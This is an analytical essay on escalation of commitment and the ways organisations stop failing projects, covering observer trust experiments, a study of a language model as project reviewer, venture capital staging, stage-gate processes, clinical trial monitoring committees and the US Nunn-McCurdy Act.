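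The 1997 experiments suggested the opposite, but the two findings are compatible because involvement in the first decision makes people stick to whatever they decided. People who decided to build a product tend to keep building it, while those who decided to test it and then choose tend to follow that plan.

Presenting projects as options also seems better than Dunegan and colleagues' method of criticizing the sponsor, because it gives her no reason to hide bad results. But it depends on how people understood the project at the beginning, which a company can't change once the project is failing. The people in these studies had also not spent years arguing for a project in public. Voters may take a policy as a promise even if the politician presented it as a trial.

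### How other people see the person who stops

Dorison and colleagues first asked 429 people to judge a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product's development when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that he finished the product, and others that he cut his losses. Those who read that he finished it gave him higher ratings for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference in ratings of his ability was smaller and not significant. People seem to have seen persistence as a sign of good character more than of good judgement.

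In the second experiment, 602 people read the same story and learned which option another participant had supposedly chosen. They could then send that person some of their bonus, which the researchers would triple before the recipient decided how much to return. On average, they sent 60% of the bonus to people who had escalated and 47% to people who had stopped. By the researchers' calculation, those who had escalated received 29% more money.

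The observers were not being foolish. In the third experiment, 1,589 people made the choice themselves, and those who escalated later returned 35% of the money, compared with 31% for those who stopped. People who see a project through may also be more likely to keep their word. (Across the three experiments, Dorison and colleagues recruited 3,888 people but analysed the answers of 2,620, mostly because many failed comprehension checks that the researchers had specified in advance.)

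People did not escalate detectably more or less often when an observer would see their choice, so letting sponsors decide in private probably wouldn't fix the problem. Dorison and colleagues think people may have already absorbed how others would judge them, and recommend a culture in which people earn trust by weighing costs and benefits carefully.

If observers trust people who stay consistent, a sponsor who ends her own project loses trust that an outsider would keep, because the outsider never promised to finish it. This could be one of the better arguments for an outside reviewer. A sponsor who privately thinks that a project should end might welcome a reviewer who takes the decision away from her. Dorison and colleagues did not test whether outsiders keep that trust, since all the decision makers in their experiments were responsible for the project from the beginning. Observers could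 also distrust a newcomer who ends something that many people worked on.

### A language model as the reviewer

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has no career to protect and no colleagues to disappoint, so it might seem a good reviewer. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on this kind of decision in 6,500 trials, beginning with Staw's scenario. After bad results, the model gave the original division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million when the prompt said that it had made the first choice, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. After good results, it gave more than $14 million in both cases. This is the opposite of escalation, but Staw's experiment is famous, and the model's training data may have included discussions of it.

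Barkett and colleagues then had the model advise a vice-president who proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to switch to the other. The table shows how often the model supported his plan.

| The vice-president's plan | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvest in the same division | 28 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Switch to the other division | 429 of 500 | 63 of 500 |

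Barkett and colleagues emphasize that the model never supported reinvestment after bad results. But it also rejected most proposals to leave the failing division, and it usually supported leaving a division that was recovering. Of 1,000 trials of each kind, it supported the plan that the results favoured in 91 and the plan that they counted against in 429. Part of this may come from the prompts, because only those with bad results said that senior management was watching closely. In any case, a reviewer like this would be little use, since it would stop failing projects but could not recognize good ones.

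The results changed again when two copies of the model discussed the decision in trials where the earlier investment had gone badly. Barkett and colleagues report that pairs of equals escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%), while pairs in which one copy decided and the other only advised escalated in 115 of 249 (46.2%). If these figures are right, letting models discuss a decision as equals removes the main advantage of using them.

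However, the paper's figures call for caution because some are inconsistent. It gives the average share of money for one of the divisions as 0.992 in the first kind of pair and 0.462 in the second, which would make the overall average about 0.73, but it reports 0.487. It also gives about 68 as the number of cases of escalation expected in each group if the type of pair made no difference, but the reported percentages imply about 182. Since 68 is roughly the expected number of cases without escalation, the wording could be a slip, or the two categories could have been swapped somewhere in the analysis.

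In the last study, the prompt cast the model as a vice-president who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The prompt was extreme, but the result shows that a model's lack of a personal stake depends on its instructions. If the sponsor writes them, or decides which documents the model sees, the review is no more independent than one by the sponsor's own staff.

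Barkett and colleagues tested only one model, and newer ones may behave differently. An organization that wanted to use a model as a reviewer could first test it on past projects with known outcomes, including some that looked bad halfway through but later succeeded. It would need to give the model only the information available at the time, and choose projects the model is unlikely to have read about in training.

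## Staged funding in venture capital and at Sony Ericsson

An independent reviewer can stop a project only if somebody has to ask her before it receives more money. Staged funding provides an occasion to ask her before each payment. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies that may never make a profit, rely heavily on staged funding, and many manufacturers develop new products in a similar way. Researchers who studied both found that failing projects can survive repeated decision points.

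### How staging works in venture capital

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, called limited partners, and its own partners choose which companies to back. They rarely give a company all the money it needs at once. The first round might pay for a year's work on a prototype, and the company must then raise a second round to continue. The firm normally has the right, but no obligation, to invest in that round. A young company with little income runs out of cash without new investment, so the default in venture capital is to stop.

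Many contracts also set milestones, such as a working prototype, and deadlines for reaching them. Wolf (2018), in *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, cites Kaplan and Strömberg, who found staging in 72.8% of the contracts they sampled.

In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995), Gompers studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on a company more often if its industry had few tangible assets, spent heavily on research or had a high market value compared with the value in its accounts. Such companies are riskier because they have little to sell if they fail, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether the founder is spending the money well. A new round is the natural time for a check, so these companies in effect get shorter stages. Gompers also found that investors keep the option to drop companies that are unlikely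 to go public. So investors place decision points where they are most useful, but this doesn't show that they make good decisions at those points.

Staging also affects how founders behave. In Wolf's mathematical model, an investor who sees a late milestone can't tell whether the project is poor or the founder worked slowly. The founder can exploit this, because a pessimistic investor has to offer a larger reward to keep him working on the next stage. The best contract in the model therefore gives a founder who succeeds early a longer deadline for the second stage, and may replace one who succeeds late. Even this contract ends some projects too soon, because keeping the founder working longer costs the investor too much.

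### Why investors keep paying

Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, examined American venture capital investments between 1989 and 2004 and interviewed people in the industry. Firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, although expected returns fell with each round.

Part of this pattern could be sensible, because weak companies tend to drop out early, so the survivors should need stopping less often, and because investors usually accept lower returns from safer companies. Guler's dissertation, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, offers a further test of whether investors stopped at the right times. If they did, the pattern of their decisions over successive rounds should have matched the pattern of the companies' successes, but the two differed systematically in data from 1989 to 2001.

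Guler's interviews suggested that individual bias explained only part of the overinvestment. Partners in the same firm had relationships to protect, and co-investors pressed one another to continue. Devigne, Manigart and Wright describe this pressure in *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making*. Under a "pay-to-play" clause, an investor who refuses to join a later round loses rights or an extra part of her stake. Investors also expect one another to stand by a struggling company, and one who leaves may not hear about the next good deal.

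Suppose a company asks an investor for another $5 million, which will add only $4 million to the value of her shares. She should refuse. But if refusing triggers a clause that costs her $3 million of the value she already holds, she loses $1 million by paying and $3 million by refusing, so she pays. Her decision is rational and not influenced by sunk costs. Yet if every investor faces the same clause, they may all fund a company that none of them thinks is worth the money.

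In data from 1979 to 2001, Guler found that venture capital firms differed in how well they ended failing investments, and that these differences predicted their long-run performance. Guler found no differences in how well they managed successful investments. Firms with more experience and less organizational slack (spare resources) seemed to be better at stopping. Rita McGrath, a management scholar who had recommended shutting down uncertain projects that miss their goals, called the 2007 study "sobering" in *Venture Capitalists may not be so good at stopping failing projects* (2007). She suspected that ordinary companies would do far worse than professional investors.

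Distance from the company seems to help investors avoid escalation. Devigne and colleagues followed 1,060 investors through 1,618 rounds of funding in 684 technology companies from seven European countries. Domestic investors tended to escalate, while foreign investors ended failing investments efficiently, even when they worked through a local branch. Devigne and colleagues think foreign investors have weaker ties to the founder and feel less pressure from local co-investors. They suggest that branches benefit from investment committees that include executives from abroad, and recommend that domestic firms set up similar committees.

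Foreign investors don't choose companies at random, however. They tend to prefer later-stage companies, which have more information available and may be easier to judge. Earlier studies cited by Devigne and colleagues found that international investors had fewer successful exits, meaning profitable sales of their stakes. They may pick worse companies or stop funding some that would have recovered.

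### The gates at Sony Ericsson

Manufacturers often use a version of staging called a stage-gate process. A team develops a product in stages, and at the gate after each stage, managers decide whether to provide resources for the next one. They base the decision largely on a business case, which forecasts the product's costs and sales. Ideally, weak projects end at an early gate, before they have cost much.

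Klingebiel and Esser's *Stage-Gate Escalation* (2020) reviewed how Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker, allocated resources under a stage-gate process. The review covered ten years, according to Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2021). It found three ways in which projects escalated through the gates.

In the early stages, nobody could show that a business case was wrong. If a team forecasts that two million people will buy a phone that exists only as a design, a sceptical manager can doubt the number but has little evidence against it. Stopping at an early gate saves the most money, but that is also when managers have the least reason to stop any particular project.

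Better information arrived in the later stages, but by then people were focused on finishing the product and less interested in updating the forecast. Suppose a phone will cost another 10 to bring to the shops, and its original business case predicted that sales would bring in 60. If a competitor's new model has since cut the likely figure to 8, the company should stop. Managers still using the old business case will compare 10 with 60 and continue.

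Sometimes people did revise a business case downwards, but this appeared to make the company less likely to end the project. Klingebiel and Esser link this to the extra attention that a downward revision attracted within the organization. Senior managers who look closely at a troubled project may try to rescue it and come to feel responsible for it. This fits Feldman and Wong's experiments, in which people who received bad news wanted to do something. But the attention may not be the cause. If teams tend to submit a worse forecast only once they have a rescue plan, the projects with downward revisions would be the ones most likely to survive anyway.

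Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from a second company, so they were probably not peculiar to Sony Ericsson. The last two patterns suggest that a company should update every business case at every gate, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Managers would then have a current forecast, and downward revisions would be routine rather than alarming. Updating wouldn't solve the problem at the early gates, where the company has no better information.

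Gates can also lead companies to drop projects that would have succeeded. *Get fat fast* examines this risk, particularly when people tend to underestimate the workload at the start.

### The dispute over real options

At each stage the funder buys a real option, a right to continue of the kind that Boulding and colleagues described to participants in their 2017 study. The idea comes from finance, where an investor can pay a small amount now for the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. If the share never rises above the fixed price, the investor lets the option expire and loses only the amount paid for it.

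Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that the comparison with share options doesn't hold for many of the projects managers apply it to. The holder of a share option can't change the share's value, everyone can see its market price, and the option expires on a known date. A team developing a new technology can change the technology or look for different customers, and it may have no deadline. A failed test shows only that one version failed with one group of customers, given a certain amount of time and money. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". If a team can redefine its project's goal, the project may therefore never reach the point at which it was supposed to end.

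Cheap tests can make this worse. In the example from the first section, a test costs 5, finishing costs another 35 and success is worth 100, so the test is worth buying if the chance of success is above about 8%. Suppose the test fails and the team proposes trying the technology in a different market. It only has to persuade the company that the chance there is above 8%, which nobody can disprove. If the true chance is 3%, each new test loses about 3 on average. After ten failed markets, each test will have looked cheap, but the company will have spent 50 on them, more than the 40 that the whole project would have cost.

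Adner and Levinthal also point out that a senior executive with twenty projects can treat each as an option, but the managers of one project may have their careers tied to it and know little about the alternatives. Staff at one high-technology firm used "death row" for projects that the company had formally decided to end but that continued anyway.

Adner and Levinthal propose limiting projects artificially, by fixing the technical approach, the target market and the deadline at the start. But a team that fails at its original task may have discovered something valuable, which the company then ignores. They conclude that real options suit well-defined investments, such as an overseas factory or a licence, better than open-ended development of new technology.

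McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that this overemphasizes abandonment. A company can also expand a project, shrink it or use its results elsewhere, and these choices are part of what makes an option valuable. They argue that rigid exit criteria don't allow for learning, because a company writes them when it knows least about the project. They also point to other ways of ending projects, such as changing the managers, publicly limiting spending and separating the people who start a project from those who evaluate it.

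They illustrate their approach with a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services. McGrath challenged the team to make the plan more like an option. The team switched to small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it already existed, and postponed the bigger plans until it had resolved the main uncertainties. The company later added the project to an existing business and closed the separate venture. The smaller commitment made this change easier, but an outsider prompted the redesign, and the example can't show whether the team would have redesigned the plan on its own.

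Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, argues that escalation arises mainly outside unregulated, profit-seeking firms, and that companies need flexible timing when returns are volatile. The point about timing is sound, since a fixed date can force a company to give up while prices are temporarily low. The claim about where escalation arises is hard to reconcile with Guler's later findings on venture capitalists, who compete for profit and have experience and strong incentives to stop.

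Adner and Levinthal reply in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that the critics treat a strategic tradeoff as a simple problem of implementation. A company that wants to stop projects reliably has to give up some of the discoveries that come from letting teams explore, and better project management won't remove that tradeoff. A more recent article, *Deepening the real options debate*, acknowledges that earlier replies left the impression that real options had lost the argument, but defends real options as a way to plan sequences of decisions that can allow for learning and behavioural biases.

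Adner and Levinthal have the better case on escalation. McGrath and colleagues are right that a project's goals should sometimes change, but Sony Ericsson's staff often left their forecasts unchanged in the later stages, even though they had learned more by then. Freedom to revise a plan doesn't help much if the people revising it mainly want to finish the project.

### When staging reduces escalation

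Staging works best when an early and inexpensive test can produce convincing bad news. If nobody has learned anything since the previous gate, the funder is only paying in instalments. The test should address the assumption most likely to make the project fail, even if the team would rather begin with the part it knows how to do. For a phone, this might mean asking shops for orders before designing the case. Staging can also forgo the efficiency gains from paying up front. Roth, a finance researcher at Stanford, weighs those gains against the value of waiting and finds that when founders are optimistic, it matters how precise the information arriving between stages is.

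The goal has to stay fixed for the length of a stage, but the company can still pursue unexpected discoveries. If a team misses its milestone but finds a promising new use for the technology, the company can end the project and let the team propose the new use as a separate one. The proposal would need its own forecast and would compete with other projects for money. The company should also record the number of earlier attempts in the new proposal, or a team could restart the same project indefinitely under different names.

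Stopping a project is easier when there is a better use for the money. *On the Return to Venture Capital* (Jovanovic and Szentes, 2007) models venture capitalists as scarce and therefore eager to end failing companies and move on to new ones. This may be why Guler found that firms with less slack were better at stopping. She also found that a fund's limited duration can encourage overinvestment, perhaps because partners near the end of a fund have little time to start with another company. A funder should therefore compare a project's next stage with specific alternatives, because the general possibility of spending the money elsewhere is easy to ignore.

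Finally, the funder needs to be able to refuse without suffering for it. An investor bound by a pay-to-play clause can refuse, but only at a heavy penalty, and a manager who has spent months rescuing a phone will find it hard to end the project at the next gate. Firms can reduce the manager's problem by having someone else decide. Investors have to deal with the penalty before they sign, because the terms they accept in an early round can determine whether they can afford to refuse a later one.

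## Independent monitoring committees in clinical trials

A drug company halfway through a large trial, like an investor asked to fund another round, may find it hard to stop. It may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and stopping often means giving up the drug. If the drug is harmful, delay can also kill patients. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outsiders who examine the results as they accumulate and advise whether to continue. The committee combines a stop rule with independent review. In 1967, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed formal committees like these because they did not expect people closely involved in a trial to judge its early results objectively.

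### Who sits on the committee and who decides

A randomized trial assigns some patients to the new treatment and others to a control group, which receives a placebo or the usual treatment. In a blinded trial, patients and doctors don't know who is in which group. The sponsor is the company or public body that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it.

FDA, the US drug regulator, gives its current advice in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which it still lists as a draft and which will replace its 2006 guidance. It recommends a committee of doctors from the relevant specialty and a biostatistician, with an ethicist for unusually risky trials. Apart from their pay for serving, members should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and they should have no other role in the trial. FDA also advises against appointing people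 with strong views about the treatment, which fits Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' finding about newcomers' preferences.

The committee's independence is limited because the sponsor usually helps appoint its members and receives their advice. The FDA warns against defining independence too rigidly, since the researchers who know most about a treatment have usually worked with others in the field.

Normally, only the committee and the statistician who prepares its reports see the results for each group. The sponsor's staff can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment, but they leave before the committee discusses the comparison. This secrecy is mainly needed because people who knew the interim results might run the trial differently. It also prevents much of the distortion that Boulding and colleagues found among executives, because a sponsor can't explain away results it hasn't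 seen. Under the protocol for *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a trial of stopping antibiotics, the committee tells the trial's leaders only whether it recommends continuing.

A committee can recommend continuing the trial unchanged, suspending recruitment, modifying the trial (for example, by dropping a dose) or ending it. It can recommend ending a trial because the treatment is doing harm, because the treatment clearly works, or because the trial is unlikely to show that it works.

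The sponsor makes the final decision, but guidance from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, makes it hard to reject a committee's advice to stop without others knowing. Under *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020), a sponsor that rejects such advice should record its reasons, and EMA strongly advises it to notify the regulators and the ethics committees that oversee the trial. EMA also suggests involving senior managers who are independent of the trial. If the sponsor and committee still cannot agree, the committee may go to an ethics committee or regulator itself.

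Many trials have no committee. US rules require one only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one when patients are at risk of death or serious illness. Among almost 14,000 trials in children covered by *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*, 39.7% reported having a committee.

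### Why boundaries are fixed in advance

A monitoring committee works under a written charter, which should be in place before it sees any comparison between the trial's groups. The rules for stopping a trial can be very specific. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the protocol for a trial in patients whose bowel cancer has spread within the abdomen, sets a first check after 80 patients. The trial stops then if fewer than half of the patients in the experimental group have had the complete operation, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than in the control group. The steering committee, which runs the trial, can depart from the monitoring committee's advice but must tell the ethics committee.

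Most boundaries also have to allow for chance. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a treatment with no effect would produce one at least that large in under 5% of trials. They calculate z by dividing the difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. The 5% level corresponds to a z of 1.96 in either direction.

That calculation assumes a single test. If a committee tests five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as z passes 1.96, a treatment with no effect will give a false alarm in about 14% of trials. With five independent tests the rate would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The committee's rate is lower because each test includes the data from the earlier ones.

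In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that keep the total chance of a false positive at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at early looks. For five looks, the z-score required at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k). The table applies this formula to an invented trial with two equal groups that will end after 400 deaths. It shows how unevenly the deaths must be split between the groups before the committee stops the trial.

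| Look | Deaths so far | Split needed if z must pass 1.96 each time | O'Brien-Fleming z | Split needed under O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 49 to 31 | 4.56 | 61 to 19 |
| 2 | 160 | 93 to 67 | 3.23 | 101 to 59 |
| 3 | 240 | 136 to 104 | 2.63 | 141 to 99 |
| 4 | 320 | 178 to 142 | 2.28 | 181 to 139 |
| 5 | 400 | 220 to 180 | 2.04 | 221 to 179 |

In this example, the O'Brien-Fleming rule requires the same gap of 42 deaths at every look, which is very large among 80 deaths but modest among 400. The early looks make the final test only slightly stricter, since it requires just one more death on the worse side than a single test would.

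The 5% holds only if the committee fixes the boundaries before seeing the data. Otherwise, someone who saw a split of 49 to 31 at the first look could argue that 1.96 had been the right threshold all along. Some trials use a simpler rule. In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, the committee works on the principle that stopping early may need a difference of at least three standard errors. A useless treatment would pass that threshold so rarely that the number of looks hardly matters, and the trial has no fixed schedule for them.

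Changing the measure of success partway through a trial causes similar trouble. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* (Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues, 2008) describes CAPRICORN, a trial of the heart drug carvedilol. Its main outcome was death from any cause. After the monitoring committee noted that fewer patients than expected were dying, the steering committee added a second main outcome, death or admission to hospital for heart disease. It set the threshold at p < 0.045 for the new outcome, which left p < 0.005 for deaths. The results were p = 0.30 for the new outcome and p = 0.03 for deaths, so the trial failed on both, but it would have succeeded under its original rule.

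### Boundaries for harm and futility

Committees usually require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. Stopping on a false alarm may deprive future patients of a useful drug, but waiting for near-certainty means giving patients a treatment that is probably killing them. The FDA notes an exception when a drug seems to improve the trial's main outcome but a possible side effect is emerging. The committee may then need a more precise estimate of the side effect to weigh it against the benefit.

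Stopping a trial for futility is the closest equivalent to ending a failing project, because the treatment need not be harming anyone. The committee estimates the chance that the trial would succeed if it ran to the end. Suppose the trial in the table was designed to have about an 80% chance of success if the treatment cuts the death rate by a quarter. At the third look, each group has had 120 deaths. With 160 deaths still to come, the treated group would need 42 fewer of them than the control group for the trial to succeed.

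Even if the treatment is as good as the designers hoped, the trial's chance of success is now about 7%. If the treatment does nothing, the chance is below one in a thousand. A committee with a futility threshold of 10% would recommend stopping. A threshold set too high would end some trials of treatments that work.

### CAST and torcetrapib

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Its investigators first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients who responded to continue the drug or take a placebo.

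In April 1989 the monitoring board recommended stopping two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. The preliminary report that August covered an average of ten months of follow-up. In that time, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs were supposed to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from abnormal heart rhythm, but there were 33 of these among patients on the drugs and 9 among those on placebo.

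A simple calculation from the total deaths gives a z of about 3.9, which is well beyond three standard errors but short of the O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 4.56 at the first of five looks. A board that required as much evidence of harm as of benefit might have let the trial continue while more patients died.

The investigators carried on with the third drug, moricizine, which had not shown the same harm. They stopped that part in 1991, after 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest during the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. The committee could end the use of a particular drug, but the investigators kept testing the idea behind all three for another two years. This resembles Adner and Levinthal's point that one failed test rarely rules out the next version of a project.

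Pfizer's torcetrapib was a more direct test of whether a company would give up a large investment. Pfizer had reportedly spent about $800 million developing the drug, which raised HDL, often called good cholesterol. The main trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with an older cholesterol drug, and half took the older drug alone. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL, the harmful kind, had fallen by 25%.

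The monitoring committee found 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the comparison group. On 2 December 2006, Pfizer followed the committee's advice to end the trial and also stopped developing the drug. Two days earlier, its chief executive had praised torcetrapib to investors. The difference in deaths has a z-score of only about 2.7, so the committee acted on much weaker evidence than it would have needed to declare an early success. Further follow-up supported the decision, and the final count was 93 deaths against 59.

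The heart drugs suppressed extra beats and torcetrapib improved cholesterol, as intended. A sponsor who followed only those measures would have thought the drugs were working. The committees noticed the harm because they compared deaths among treated patients with deaths in a comparison group.

### The COVID-19 trials

RECOVERY, a British trial run from Oxford, tested several treatments for hospital patients with COVID-19, including hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted and the FDA had authorized for emergency use in March 2020. In May, *The Lancet* published an analysis of hospital records that suggested the drug increased deaths. The World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial. RECOVERY's monitoring committee checked the trial's data, found no strong reason to suspend recruitment and advised the investigators to continue.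 *The Lancet* retracted the analysis on 4 June, after attempts to verify the records failed.

On the same day, the committee examined the results again at the request of the British medicines regulator and recommended that the chief investigators look at the unblinded results for hydroxychloroquine. They stopped enrolling patients for the drug the next day. Of 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 patients on usual care. The ratio of the death rates was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.26, so the drug could have cut the death rate by 2% at most, too little to justify continuing. The FDA withdrew its authorization ten days after enrollment stopped.

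The committee resisted pressure first to stop the trial on bad evidence, and then to keep going with a drug that many people wanted to work. It could do so because the trial had a large control group of its own. The final decision didn't follow a scheduled interim analysis, so it depended more on judgement than the O'Brien-Fleming scheme would allow.

The dispute over AstraZeneca's vaccine was about how the company announced its results, not about whether to stop the trial. On 22 March 2021, the company announced that its US trial had found the vaccine 79% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, based on 141 cases up to mid-February. The monitoring committee, which had seen later data, wrote to the company and the US government bodies involved, objecting that the figure might be out of date. According to press accounts of the letter, the committee put efficacy between 69% and 74%. Early on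 23 March, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had helped fund the trial, made the committee's concern public. Two days later, AstraZeneca announced 76%, based on 190 cases.

The two figures from AstraZeneca were well within each other's margins of error, so the correction changed little about the vaccine. But the committee was able to contradict its sponsor in the middle of a pandemic, when governments badly wanted good news. It had the help of a powerful public institute, which had received its letter and chose to publicize it. A committee that reports only to a company would usually have to try to persuade the company before going to a regulator.

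### How often sponsors follow the advice

Committee members report that sponsors almost always accept their recommendations, according to *Understanding the functions and operations of data monitoring committees* (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017). The study included a survey of 143 people, among them 76 committee members and 52 people who organized committees for sponsors, and focus groups with 42. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, the public-private partnership that ran the survey, presented further results at its *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015). Members said that they had felt no pressure from sponsors to reach a particular decision, and that any pressure came from other members. Regulators and ethics board members added that an ethics board will ask a sponsor that doesn't make a recommended change to explain why.

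This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Respondents volunteered, and CTTI did not know how many people had seen the invitation. According to FDA, committees most often recommend continuing as planned, which sponsors welcome. If committees made 95 recommendations to continue and 5 to stop, sponsors could accept all 95, reject 2 of the 5, and still have followed 98% of the advice. How often sponsors accept recommendations to stop would be a much better measure.

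Trials with interim checks often stop early, however. Tharmanathan and colleagues searched eight leading medical journals from June 2000 to May 2005 and found 586 trials that reported an interim analysis, most of them with a committee. Of these, 129 (22%) ended early: 53 for benefit, 22 for harm, 28 for futility and 26 for other reasons. The true share may be higher, because some stopped trials may go unpublished. The review doesn't report how many sponsors continued against advice, but it shows that stopping is an ordinary event in medicine, which makes it easier for the next sponsor to accept.

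### What a war lacks

A control group did most of the work in these cases. A death rate of 25.7% among patients on hydroxychloroquine means little until someone compares it with 23.5%. A government that continues an offensive can't observe the same war without it, so its generals can always claim that stopping would have been worse. (An army can sometimes create a comparison for an AI system by having people do part of the same work, which makes a sequential test possible.)

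The outcomes in a trial are also easy to count, and the people who count them often don't know which treatment a patient received. Armies can count their own casualties, but aims such as weakening an enemy's willingness to continue are harder to measure, and the officers who report progress usually know what their superiors hope to hear.

A drug company can find reviewers with no stake in its trial because most specialists don't work for the company. In wartime, the people with the necessary knowledge and access to secrets tend to serve in the government fighting the war, and even a retired general may have friends in the campaign or a reputation tied to its strategy.

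A company that sponsors a trial has a strong reason to follow the committee's advice, because it needs the regulator's approval to sell its drug and would have to explain why it ignored a warning. A government at war has no regulator above it. Legislatures and courts might play part of that role, but they often defer to the executive on military matters.

Stopping a trial is also fairly safe, since the patients go back to usual care, but an army that halts an attack may have to hold a worse position against an enemy that is still fighting. A stop rule can also change how an enemy behaves, which it can't do to a disease. An enemy who knew that a government would withdraw after 10,000 deaths would have a reason to cause them.

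## The US law on weapons cost overruns and the Pentagon's independent test office

A government has no regulator above it, but its legislature can write a stop rule into law, as the US Congress has done for expensive weapons. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, the Pentagon must tell Congress when a major weapon's cost rises past a set threshold. Since 2009 it has also had to end the programmes with the largest overruns unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that they should continue. The act covers only cost. A separate office, created by Congress in 1983, judges whether weapons work, so that the people who want a weapon do not also judge its test results.

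Congress passed the act after large overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016). Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy, who proposed it, hoped that bad publicity about overruns would make officials ask whether a weapon was still worth buying. In the 1981 debate, Senator John Tower criticized the reports, comparing them to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

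### What counts as a breach

The act covers programmes that will cost more than about $3.1 billion to buy or $525 million to develop, in 2020 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). A contract for a commercial AI model can fall well below both figures. The Pentagon tracks two unit costs for each programme. One divides the whole cost of development, construction and purchase by the number of units, and the other divides the purchase cost alone. It compares both with a baseline estimate from the programme's formal start, leaving out inflation. The law's cost-growth thresholds apply to either unit cost (govinfo, *Title 10—Armed Forces*).

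| Type of breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

In 2006 Congress began measuring cost growth against the original baseline as well, because the Pentagon had been able to avoid a breach by revising the estimate. Suppose a missile's unit cost starts at $100 million, and the Pentagon resets the baseline after each rise of 20%. The cost rises to $120 million, then $144 million, then $173 million. No single rise reaches 25%, yet the missile now costs 73% more than the original estimate. The 2006 change immediately put 11 more programmes in breach.

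Unit cost is an awkward measure of a failing project because it includes money already spent. The Pentagon once cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600. Each bomb became slightly cheaper to make, but the fixed costs, including those already paid, were spread over fewer bombs, so the programme's unit cost rose by 17% and the Pentagon had to report a significant breach. Congress has since relaxed some of the consequences when a change in quantity causes a critical breach.

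Managers can also work around the measure. The Marine Corps reportedly cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach. A smaller order normally raises the average cost, so the cut could have helped only if the dropped helicopters were more expensive than the rest.

### From a breach to a certification

A programme manager reports unit costs every quarter, and immediately if there is reason to think the programme has crossed a threshold. The report goes to the senior buying official of the army, navy or air force, who decides whether there has been a breach. If so, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 45 days of the manager's report, or of the end of the quarter if the report was routine.

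After a significant breach, the Pentagon need do nothing more. After a critical breach, the Secretary must find out what caused the growth. The Secretary and the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), who heads the Pentagon's cost analysts, must also estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned or with reasonable changes, the rough cost of alternatives, and how much money other programmes would lose. These estimates leave out sunk costs.

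The Secretary must then end the programme unless he certifies five findings to Congress. He has 60 days from the date the Pentagon's regular cost report to Congress is due. The table lists the findings in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* and what each depends on.

| The Secretary must certify that | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Continuing is essential to national security | The Secretary's judgement, since the law sets no measure |
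| No alternative would provide acceptable capability for less money | How the military has defined the capability it requires |
| The new unit cost estimates are reasonable | The Director of CAPE, who has to determine this |
| The programme has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it | Which programmes the Pentagon chooses to cut |
| The management structure can control the cost | The Secretary's judgement of managers who are often new |

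The Secretary must also send Congress the analysis and his reasons for each finding. If Congress does not receive the certification, the Pentagon may not commit money to major contracts under the programme.

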